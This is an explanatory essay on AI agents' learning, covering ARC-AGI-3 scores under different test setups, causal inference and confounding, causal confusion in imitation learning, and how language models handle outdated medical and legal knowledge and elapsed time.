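The rest of the test setup can matter even more, as it did with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each game is played on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them finished.

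The launch report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the score for each completed level as

(actions a typical successful person needed / actions the system needed)²

with a cap slightly above 1. A system that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level. To save money, the foundation stops a run at five times the human count, so a system that would have needed six times as many gets the same zero as one that never understood the game.

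Frontier models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 the best at 0.50%. These scores alone did not show that the models were unable to learn how an unfamiliar world works. On a version of one game, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% when it ran inside software that researchers at Duke University had built for the benchmark. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without that software. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that the models could read the grid, but that help designed around known games did not carry over to new ones. Its official setup therefore gives every model the same minimal instructions and no tools.

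In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identified a more general problem with the official setup, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on every turn. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but the setup deleted the oldest parts once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, as it does in its own products, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. These games are easier than the private ones that count officially, and OpenAI was testing its own model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its standard approach keeps comparisons fair.

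ARC Prize has since tested models both ways on private games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) gives the September results. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize on GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | No comparable score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | No comparable score |
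| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard setup and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the adapted one, so the gap between them is partly due to the setup. On the standard setup alone, the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large. Reasoning effort hardly mattered on the adapted setup, where GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level, while its standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. GPT-6 Astra could evidently learn the games, and much of its trouble on the standard setup came from losing track of what it had worked out.

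The standard score still measures something useful, because the model has to decide which notes to keep, as an agent would in a product that deletes old messages. For a product that preserves the model's reasoning, the adapted score is the better guide.

The weakness that ARC-AGI-3 measured was almost total at first but had nearly disappeared eight months later, at least in the best models on the adapted setup. Other models have not caught up. In ARC Prize's list of results, Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the two earlier sets of visual puzzles, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. We can't tell from these scores alone how much of that gap comes from the setup.

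The rapid progress fits Sutton's prediction that general learning will close such gaps, but practice on similar games could also have contributed. The foundation suspects it did with the earlier puzzles. While solving one, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, the benchmark's own numbering, which was not in its instructions. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes practice less useful but doesn't rule it out. The games also have fixed rules, set goals and no randomness. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that a model can discover what its actions cause, but much weaker evidence that it can judge probabilities or weigh one outcome against another.

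## Causation: acting on correlations

A player of an ARC-AGI-3 game can press a control and watch what happens, but agents doing real jobs often have to learn from records of what other people did. They can then make the same mistake as the waterworks agent, which concluded that stopping pumps made them fail, when the pumps that failed were already faulty.

### Observing, intervening and imagining otherwise

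Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. The lowest is association, which concerns what one observation implies about another, such as what share of vibrating pumps have a worn bearing. The second is intervention, written do(x), which concerns the effect of an action, such as what share of bearings would be worn if engineers damped the vibration. The third is the counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened had something been different. After a breakdown, for example, an engineer might ask whether the pump would have survived if someone had damped its vibration last month.

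Data from one level generally do not settle questions at the next. Suppose half the pumps vibrate, and bearings are worn in 80% of the vibrating pumps and 20% of the others, or 50% overall. If vibration wears out bearings, damping every pump from the start would reduce the share of worn bearings to 20%. If worn bearings cause the vibration, damping would leave the share at 50%. The records look the same in both cases, and collecting more of them would only make the 80% and 20% estimates more precise.

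Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general version of this, the causal hierarchy theorem. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) summarises the theorem as showing that the answers to all observational questions are almost never enough to answer all interventional ones. Observational data can answer some interventional questions if one already knows enough about what causes what.

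Experiments can similarly leave third-level questions unanswered. Suppose the waterworks tries a new lubricant on randomly chosen pumps, and half the pumps that get it fail, as do half of those that don't. The lubricant may do nothing, or it may save every pump that would have failed and ruin every pump that would have survived. The trial gives the same result either way. But if a pump fails with the lubricant, it would also have failed without it in the first case, and would have survived in the second.

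### Adjusting for a confounder

A confounder is a variable that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, so that they vary together even if neither produces the other. When the records include the confounder z, the adjustment formula gives the effect of an intervention from observational data:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z), summed over the values of z

The formula follows from a causal model in which z influences both x and y, and x influences y. The probability of any combination of the three is P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x, z). The middle factor describes how x normally gets its value, for example how doctors choose a treatment. An intervention overrides that process, which removes the middle factor and leaves the other two unchanged. Summing their product over z gives the formula.

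The observed P(y | x) is the sum over z of P(y | x, z) × P(z | x), which weights each value of z by how common it is among those who received x. Adjustment uses the same rates, P(y | x, z), but weights each value of z by how common it is in the whole population.

The classic example is a 1986 British study of kidney-stone treatments. It compared 350 patients who had open surgery with 350 whose surgeons removed the stone through a small puncture. The table shows how many treatments succeeded.

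| Stones | Open surgery | Puncture |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

The puncture looks better overall, yet open surgery did better on small stones and on large ones. Surgeons had used open surgery mostly on the hard cases: 75% of its patients had large stones, against 23% of the puncture patients. Of all 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones, so the adjusted success rates are:

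- open surgery: 0.93 × 0.51 + 0.73 × 0.49 ≈ 83%
- puncture: 0.87 × 0.51 + 0.69 × 0.49 ≈ 78%

Adjusting for stone size reverses the ranking. The adjusted figures give the true effects only if nothing else influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If surgeons also avoided open surgery in frail patients, and nobody recorded frailty, the adjusted figures are still wrong.

Adjusting for the wrong variable can also do harm. Suppose the rows of the table had been blood pressure after treatment instead of stone size, and treatments had been assigned at random. The treatment would then work partly by changing blood pressure, so holding blood pressure fixed would remove part of the effect. The right comparison would be the overall one, 78% against 83%, and the puncture would be the better choice. The numbers are identical in both versions, so the analyst has to know that stone size is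 set before treatment.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned rules that people could read, including a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes this case and reports the same pattern in a newer model whose parts doctors could inspect.

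Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the care worked. The rule was therefore sound as a prediction about patients who would go on receiving that care. Using it to decide who could safely go home was dangerous, because sending asthma patients home would have taken away the care that kept their death rate low. That decision depends on the effect of an intervention, the second of Pearl's levels, but the model had learned only associations, which belong to the first.

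Nobody was harmed. The researchers decided against using the most accurate of the early models, a neural network, on patients, partly because they could not check it for similar rules. Testing it on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, since asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care. Adjusting for intensive care would not have helped much either, because that requires the death rate of asthma patients who did not receive it, which is hard to estimate if there are hardly any such patients.

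### Copying the driver's brake light

Engineers can also train an agent to imitate an expert by having it predict the expert's actions from what the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained with the dashboard in view can predict braking well from the light alone. When that network drives, it brakes only if the light is already on, but the light comes on only after the car brakes, so the car never brakes. A network trained with the dashboard hidden has to predict braking from the pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

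"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reproduced the effect in two simple control tasks and three Atari games by showing the agent the expert's previous action, for instance as a number in the corner of the screen. Agents that saw this action needed many more demonstrations to match those that didn't, or never matched them. In Pong, the agent with the extra information was better at predicting the expert's moves on demonstrations it had not seen, but scored fewer points when it played.

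de Haan and colleagues deliberately added the misleading cue to these games. They argue that the same thing happens without such help, and cite another team's results from a realistic driving game:

| What the imitator saw | Prediction error (perplexity) | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road and the car's recent path | 0.834 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Road only | 0.989 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the exact figures are less informative than the differences in prediction error and driving taken together. A year later, *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) took up this version of the problem, which it calls the copycat problem because an agent that can infer the expert's last action tends to repeat it.

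De Haan and colleagues proposed a remedy that relies on intervention. They trained a single network that could act on any of the 2ⁿ possible sets of causes among n inputs. They then either let versions using different sets act and compared the rewards, or asked the expert about the situations in which the versions disagreed most. Demonstrations alone could not have identified the right version, because several fitted them equally well.

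Causal errors can end up in an agent's utilities as well as in the actions it copies. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which a system was trained to infer what people wanted from their choices between pairs of examples. It relied on the wrong features even when given many comparisons. More recent work on imitation includes *GABRIL* (2025), which uses records of where human demonstrators looked to keep the learner's attention on what mattered to them.

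Acting on a false belief about causes does not always correct it. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, analyse an agent that is unsure which causal model is true, acts on its current beliefs and updates them based on what it sees. In one of their examples, a governor pays a bounty for dead cobras, people breed cobras to collect it, and he realises his mistake when the number of snakes rises. In another, a tribe believes the sun would not rise without a ritual, so it performs the ritual before every dawn and sees only sunrises that are consistent with its belief.

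Their updating rule explains the difference. The agent multiplies its belief in each model by the probability that the model gave to the observation. If two models predict the same result for the action the agent takes, their relative odds never change. An agent that restarts a pump every night to prevent a failure, and sees no failures, is in the same position as the tribe. It would learn more from one night without a restart than from another year of restarts, but it has no reason to skip one if it is already certain that the restarts prevent failures.

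### Why a robust agent needs a causal model

Perhaps an agent could avoid such errors without knowing any causes, simply by having trained on enough variety. Richens and Everitt, who work at Google DeepMind, proved that this is impossible under certain conditions. Their measure of performance is regret, the expected utility an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. They assume that:

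- a causal model describes the environment, and its variables include every common cause, although the agent may see only some of them
- distribution shifts are interventions on those variables, such as fixing a value or changing it with some probability
- the agent knows which shift has taken place and keeps its regret below a bound δ under all of them, without retraining
- the best decision depends on the state of the environment, so no single habit works everywhere
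- the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine how good the decision was, as when a model labels an X-ray

The theorem then holds for almost all environments. If δ is zero, the agent's choices determine the exact causal model of everything that influences its utility. If δ is small, they determine an approximate model, which may miss some weak causal links. Its error grows in proportion to δ. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out a policy with low regret.

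The proof shows how to infer the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent decides whether to send an engineer to a pump. Sending one costs 5, while not sending one costs 20 if the bearing is worn and nothing if it is sound. The agent should therefore send an engineer when the probability of wear is above 5/20, or 25%. An experimenter wants to find p, the probability that the bearing is worn if someone makes the pump vibrate.

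1. The experimenter announces that someone has made the pump vibrate. The agent sends an engineer, so p is above 25%.
2. The experimenter announces a lottery instead. With probability q someone has made the pump vibrate, and otherwise someone has fitted a sound bearing. The probability of wear is now q × p.
3. The experimenter lowers q until the agent stops sending an engineer. If that happens at q = 0.5, then 0.5 × p = 25%, so p is 50%.

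The experimenter repeats the procedure for a pump whose vibration someone has damped, using a worn bearing as the other prize in the lottery. If that gives 10%, vibration must cause wear, because setting the vibration changed the probability from 10% to 50%. These are the true probabilities, not just the agent's opinions, because the agent is assumed to always choose correctly. If the agent is allowed a regret of up to 1, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.4 and q = 0.6, so p could be anywhere between 42% and 63%.

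The theorem implies that an agent whose choices do not encode a good enough causal model must do badly under at least one of the shifts. That shift may never occur, however, and an agent that faces a narrower range of shifts can manage with less causal knowledge.

The theorem does not show that any existing system has a causal model, because nobody has shown that one meets its conditions. It also does not restrict how the agent works internally. An enormous table listing the right choice for every shift would qualify, though nothing in it would look like reasoning about causes. The theorem does not cover the decision to stop a pump, because stopping a pump changes whether it fails. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such decisions but did not prove it.

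A second theorem does deal with agents whose actions change the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which state it is in, it can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals. The agent's chance of reaching any such goal must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. Its choices then determine an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given result, with

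error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

To find P, the experimenter offers the agent a choice between two goals, both of which involve trying the action n times. The agent reaches the first goal if the result occurs at most r times, and the second if it occurs more than r times. As r rises from zero, a competent agent switches from the second goal to the first when r is about the number of times the result typically occurs. If it switches near r = 10 in 100 trials, P is about 10%.

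The bound is loose for rare events. Take a pump with a 10% chance of failing and an agent that achieves 80% of the best possible success rate. If the agent can handle 101 sub-goals, its choices must reveal the failure rate to within about 5 percentage points. If it can handle only 11, the margin is 15 points, so the theorem does not rule out an agent that acts as though the pump never fails. Richens and colleagues also proved that agents that pursue only immediate results need no world model.

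The method was also tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

Pursuing many goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with many shifts. If vibration and wear change in the same step, an agent can know what follows each of its actions without knowing which causes the other. It would do well until someone else damped the vibration. Neither theorem settles the disagreement between Sutton and his critics, because both theorems apply to any agent, whether its designers built in the model or it learned the model in training.

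### Open-ended questions and noisy ones

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on counterfactuals with no single right answer. Its benchmark, WhatIfBench, has 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. About half concern science and technology, and most of the rest are about history and society.

Each answer's final score is the average of two scores from GPT-5.4. For the first, GPT-5.4 broke the answer into claims and the causal links between them, and checked whether the text clearly supported each link. For the second, it scored the answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as keeping to the premise, covering the main mechanisms and admitting uncertainty.

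| Model | Causal links | Requirements | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 |

Among answers that scored below 60, the most common fault in every model was a missing or unsupported step between cause and effect. It appeared in 49% of these answers from GPT-5.5 and 70% of those from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Drifting from the premise was less common, at 15% for GPT-5.5 and between 30% and 39% for the other models.

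The scores are fairly reliable as a ranking. They correlated at 0.83 with human judgements, compared with 0.94 between human judges, and a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, put the models in the same order. It is less clear what the scores measure. The check on causal links tests whether the answer spells out a connection. A clearly stated connection can still be false, so a score of 65 doesn't mean that 35% of the reasoning was wrong.

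The instructions may also have lowered the models' scores, because the models were told to answer directly but lost marks for leaving out mechanisms. A prompt designed for causal reasoning raised GPT-5.5's overall score by only 2.6 points, but its score for causal links fell from 73 to 64 on science and technology and rose from 57 to 68 on history and society. Its apparent weakness on social questions therefore depended heavily on the prompt.

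WhatIfBench doesn't pair each question with an easier version, so its results show that the questions are hard but not that the models are brittle. *NoisyCausal* (Xu and Fu, 2026) does make that comparison. Xu and Fu generated 10,617 questions from causal models with three to seven variables, set them in everyday stories about subjects such as medicine or education, and produced clean and disturbed versions. The benchmark is recent, but the models they named are GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA and Alpaca, so the results describe older models rather than current ones.

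| Version of the question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 57.9% | 62.8% |
| Some values altered | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| Some values hidden | 52.0% | 59.8% |
| Irrelevant variable added | 49.6% | 56.3% |
| Hidden confounder added | 47.1% | 54.0% |
| Values of cause and effect swapped | 44.7% | 50.1% |
| Misleading assumption in the question | 43.8% | 48.5% |

Only some of these drops count as brittleness. A competent reasoner would ignore an irrelevant variable, such as whether a patient drinks tea, so GPT-4's 6.5-point loss from such variables is a fair measure of it. The larger losses are weaker evidence, because Xu and Fu scored answers against the clean causal model even when the disturbed evidence pointed elsewhere, and a reader who trusts the altered evidence may be reasoning well. Their illustration also gives a recovery rate of 40% for infected people and 90% for people who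 take medicine, then asks about infected people who take medicine, for whom it gives no rate. Supplying an explicit causal graph raised accuracy on every version.

### Reasoning or recall

Recent models do much better than earlier ones on formal questions about causes. CLadder, a generator of yes-or-no questions released in 2023, covers all three of Pearl's levels. Early models scored slightly above chance on it, and current reasoning models regularly score over 90%. People disagree about whether such scores show that models work out the answer from the causal structure in the question, recall facts such as that smoking causes cancer, or exploit patterns in how the questions are written.

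*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) argues for the last explanation. A model can answer many of CLadder's questions about the effect of an action by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. It can skip adjustment and still get nearly all of them right. A random forest, a simple statistical method that does not model causes, reached 87% after training on surface features of the questions. Four open language models scored 52% to 64% at first, and all scored above 94% after training on 16,000 examples, regardless of their size.

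They then deleted parts of the questions. Removing the causal structure and the background lowered five leading models' scores by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed probabilities that the calculation requires, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

These deletions prove less than Clarke and colleagues suggest, because good reasoners can beat chance on questions whose answers they cannot calculate. If a question has lost its causal structure but still gives two recovery rates, comparing them is a sensible way to guess. If it gives a 90% recovery rate for treated patients and omits the rate for the others, a careful reader would also guess that treatment helps, and would be right more than half the time.

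Their experiments on single words are harder to explain away. They asked GPT-5.2 the same question 100 times, then 100 more times for each version with one word or part of a word removed. The model always answered one question correctly, but it was almost always wrong when they removed "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question with different variable names, it was right only 8% of the time. Neither random error nor a lack of ability can explain such consistent changes. These examples come from one type of question, so they show that this kind of brittleness exists but not how common it is.

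Results on a second benchmark, CounterBench, conflict. Its questions are similar but use abstract variable names, so models have no familiar facts to recall. Clarke and colleagues report that all the leading models they tried scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than chance. Wang, Du and colleagues report between 77% and 86% for the six models they tested. A gap this large probably comes from how the teams ran the test, such as how much reasoning they allowed. Even the higher scores are weak evidence of causal reasoning, because the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79% on CounterBench.

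*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) pairs similarly worded questions that have opposite answers, so that a model cannot succeed by matching words to answers. One question asks whether rising umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon (no), and its partner asks whether the monsoon causes both (yes). A model trains on one question of each pair and is tested on the other, so the answer it learned for similar wording will be wrong. Models trained only on answers did poorly. Models trained on written reasoning steps did better, but irrelevant text placed before the steps misled them. When such text was present, models did best if training had gradually removed the written steps, so that they had to reason internally. This is some evidence that a model can follow a causal chain without writing it down. The design does not rule out recall, since anyone who knows about monsoons can answer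 both questions.

There is firmer evidence that training can produce an internal model that behaves like a causal one. Richens and Everitt cite a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training. But Othello has few rules and no hidden confounders, so this result is far from showing that training on hospital records would produce such a model.

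Recall is often enough for a decision. A doctor who remembers that stone size affects the choice of surgery does not have to rediscover this. But recall fails when the familiar facts no longer apply, and the kidney-stone table can test for this. Many models have probably seen the table in training, along with the advice to adjust for stone size. A tester can keep every number, relabel the stone-size rows as blood pressure after treatment, and state that patients were randomly assigned to treatments. The right choice then changes from open surgery to the puncture, and a model that still recommends open surgery is repeating the advice without accounting for the reason behind it.

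## Time: keeping beliefs up to date

A memorised fact can also stop applying because the world has changed since the model learned it. Coping with this takes four abilities. An agent at the waterworks has to put events in order, to know whether a repair came before or after a warning. It has to know how old its information is, since the pump manual in its training data may have a newer edition. It has to notice how much time has passed since it last checked a pump. It also has to revise its beliefs when new evidence comes in. Today's models are much better at some of these than at others.

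### How evidence ages

Suppose a standby pump is either ready or out of service, and each day it has a probability of 0.1 of switching from one state to the other. After an inspection today, the agent is 95% sure that the pump is ready. If b is its belief today and no news arrives, its belief tomorrow should be

b × 0.9 + (1 − b) × 0.1

because the pump will be ready tomorrow if it is ready now and stays that way, or if it is out of service now and switches. Each day removes a fifth of the remaining distance from 50%, so after t days the belief should be

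0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8ᵗ

| Days since the inspection | Correct belief that the pump is ready | Belief if the agent ignores elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 86% | 95% |
| 3 | 73% | 95% |
| 10 | 55% | 95% |
| 30 | 50% | 95% |

After ten days, the inspection predicts whether the pump is in service hardly better than a coin toss. An agent that ignores elapsed time still puts the probability that it is in service at 95%, because nothing it has read contradicts the inspection. If a new inspection costs 5 and relying on a pump that is out of service costs 20, the agent should inspect again once the probability that the pump is out of service passes 25%. This happens on the third day, but an agent that ignores elapsed time keeps that probability at 5% and never inspects again.

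New evidence may not rescue it either. On day ten, a sensor that is right 80% of the time reports that the pump is out of service. The correct belief falls from 55% to 23%. The stale belief falls only from 95% to 83%, although the agent has applied Bayes' rule without a mistake. (If the sensor's report arrives late and describes the pump as it was three days ago, the agent has to age the report as well.)

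An agent can also make the opposite mistake of treating yesterday's inspection as worthless and repeating it every day. How long it should rely on an inspection depends on how quickly the thing inspected changes. If the daily probability of a switch were 0.001, the belief would still be 94% after ten days, and the frame problem's default assumption that things stay as they are would do little harm. The calculation also needs the right list of states. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) argues that Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among hypotheses that the learner already understands.

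### Dates and order

Most recent models handle dates well when they are given the dates. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, asked five models 70 simple calendar questions each, such as whether a given date had passed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and hy3 answered 69 or 70 correctly. The fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, got 57 right and nearly always failed to recognise that a date was in the past.

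Models have more trouble when they must find the dates in long documents. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tests them on documents that change over time. With the text in the prompt, the best score was 91.9% on multiple-choice questions but 66.7% on putting events in order. *LexKairos* (2026), a legal benchmark, reports that models were weak at recalling when a statute applied and at working out procedural time limits. Its ordering questions use only events at least a day apart, which gives each question a single right answer but leaves out harder cases, such as events on the same day.

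### Outdated answers in medicine and law

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends, but it is only a rough guide. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model's actual knowledge may extend a few months past the stated date. The cutoff a model gives for itself may be no more accurate. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that some models give a cutoff that is too early, yet also produce made-up details about events from long after their training.

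A model's knowledge does not stop abruptly at its training cutoff. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, searched successive versions of clinical guidelines for recommendations that had changed. They turned these changes into TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

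GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1%, and one of the two other wrong answers 2.9%. If its errors were random, those two answers together would be twice as common as the outdated one, so most of its mistakes came from old knowledge rather than guessing. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, chose the outdated answer 25.3% of the time and one of the other wrong answers 14.0%, which suggests it guessed more.

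Accuracy declined roughly linearly as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that the newest guidelines appear less often in the training data because fewer people have had time to cite them. If so, a model's knowledge is already less complete for the last few years before its cutoff.

The models did even worse when a question asked what an earlier guideline had recommended. Their accuracy was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current guidelines. A doctor reviewing a treatment decision from 2018 needs to know what the guidelines recommended then.

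In another test, the models judged the old and new recommendations from each guideline for every year from 2000 to 2026. A model that knew when the guideline changed would accept the old recommendation up to that year and the new one afterwards. GPT-5 did this for 3.6% of the guidelines, and for 78.2% its answers followed no recognisable pattern. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because each pattern depends on 54 answers. If one wrong answer is enough to break the pattern, a model that is right 95% of the time would produce a clean one in only 0.95⁵⁴ ≈ 6% of cases.

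Changes in the law are a harsher test because they can reverse the correct answer overnight. For *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) generated questions about amended German statutes, and legal experts accepted 312 of them. In one, a landlord gives a tenant notice in February 2025 and the tenant objects by email. The objection is valid, but it would have been invalid before 1 January 2025 because the law then required a signed letter.

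For 115 of the questions, the law had changed after the models' training data ended. Without outside help, GPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion on 40.0% of these and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24.3%. Neither gave fully correct reasoning for any of them. Many of the questions have only two possible answers, so random guessing might have scored higher. Scores this low suggest outdated beliefs, because the old law gives the wrong answer. Both models had instructions to say when they lacked the information to answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did this 22 times and GPT-5.1 never did.

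### Looking up the current answer

The obvious remedy is retrieval, searching for relevant documents and adding them to the prompt. Prior and colleagues compared ordinary web search with a system that searched a collection of dated statutes. The system took the date of the events from the question, discarded every version of the law not in force on that date, and gave the model the most relevant remaining provisions.

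In other test cases, the older law applies. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver in March 2017 without asking a judge. This was unlawful at the time, but would have been allowed after the law changed in August 2017. The table shows how often the models reached the right conclusion.

| Model | Law that applies | No retrieval | Web search | Statutes filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
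| GPT-5.1 | Newer than the training data | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Newer than the training data | 24% | 63% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | Older version | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older version | 35% | 64% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Older version | 37% | 40% | 50% |

Filtering by date helped every model, and accuracy fell substantially when Prior and colleagues removed the filter. Choosing provisions by their similarity to the question worked about as well as choosing them from the table of contents. Web search was unreliable. When the older law applied, web search did much worse on cases from before late 2014 than on later ones, probably because search engines favour recent pages.

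Filtering was easy, however, because each question stated the date of the events. A real client may say only that something happened "before we moved". The method also needs a complete record of old versions of the law, which the German government does not publish in machine-readable form, so the researchers relied on a private website. Even with the right law in the prompt, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave fully correct reasoning only about half the time.

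Retrieval without such a filter helped less on the medical questions. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 two sets of research tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni. With ToolUniverse, GPT-5 improved from 79.7% to 85.3% on current guidelines and from 37.7% to 51.9% on earlier ones. (The starting figure for current guidelines is higher than in the main test.) With Biomni, its score on current guidelines fell to 76.6%. In one failure they examined, the agent found the right guideline but gave the wrong answer after a web search added conflicting documents.

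Retrieval can also miss relevant information. In *Time Present and Time Past*, the best score for ordering events fell from 66.7% to 31.4% when the models relied on a search that skipped parts of the timeline. And an agent will not search unless it recognises that the answer may have changed. *LLMLagBench* warns that this is easy to miss when a question does not mention time.

An agent's own memory has a similar problem. *PACMI* (2026) points out that an outdated memory may still be highly relevant to the question, so a search by relevance will return it. Deleting it is a poor solution because it may still be a correct record of the past.

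### Noticing that time has passed

A dialogue model normally sees only the text of a conversation, so unless someone states the time, a reply after two seconds looks the same as one after two weeks. *TIME* (Das, 2026) notes this problem and proposes adding the time to the model's input.

Timestamps alone have not been enough. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) wrote 76 scenarios in which an agent looks something up, the user later asks about it again, and the agent can either rely on its earlier result or call the tool again. A stock price goes out of date in minutes, while a published regulation may last for years. Each conversation had three versions with different gaps before the last message, and at least five people chose the response they preferred. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference.

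The score averages how often the agent called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it held back when they did not. An agent that always calls the tool therefore scores 50%, as does one that tosses a coin. The best of 18 models scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message. Most models called tools more often when given timestamps, including when the old answer was still good. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, so they may have used the number of messages to estimate roughly how much time had passed.

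These models date from 2025 or earlier. The Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases, which suggests they mostly overlooked the time. A general reminder that time might have passed had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most of the others.

The newer models that Su and colleagues tested did notice the time, but many failed to act on it. In one scenario, a user books a health check for 6 May, and the assistant keeps notes on how to prepare, such as by fasting. The user comes back on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. By then the fasting advice is useless, and nobody has told the assistant whether the user went to the health check.

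The user's question did not mention the date, but the agent could check a clock. The table covers conversations resumed 30 or 120 days after the event and excludes answers the judges could not classify.

| Model | Checked the clock | Treated the event as still to come after checking |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27 of 28 | 20 of 24 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 25 of 28 | 19 of 23 |
| hy3 | 25 of 28 | 3 of 24 |
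| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28 of 28 | 0 of 21 |

The fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, never checked the clock after the event and nearly always treated the event as still to come.

Su and colleagues also examined 346 responses in which the model had the current date and its reasoning was visible. In 342 of them, the model wrote that the event date had passed. Yet 116 of those 342 told the user to prepare for the event. This is the same kind of failure as in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, where systems had the facts right but chose the wrong action.

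Stating the current date in the user's message reduced the number of out-of-date answers from 71 to 28 out of 118. Adding a line stating whether the event had passed reduced it from 73 to 0 out of 123. That line compares the dates for the model, although the calendar questions show that most of these models could do this themselves. The models did no better after a longer absence. With a clock reading inserted into the conversation, 18 of 93 answers were out of date after 30 days and 30 of 93 after 120 days.

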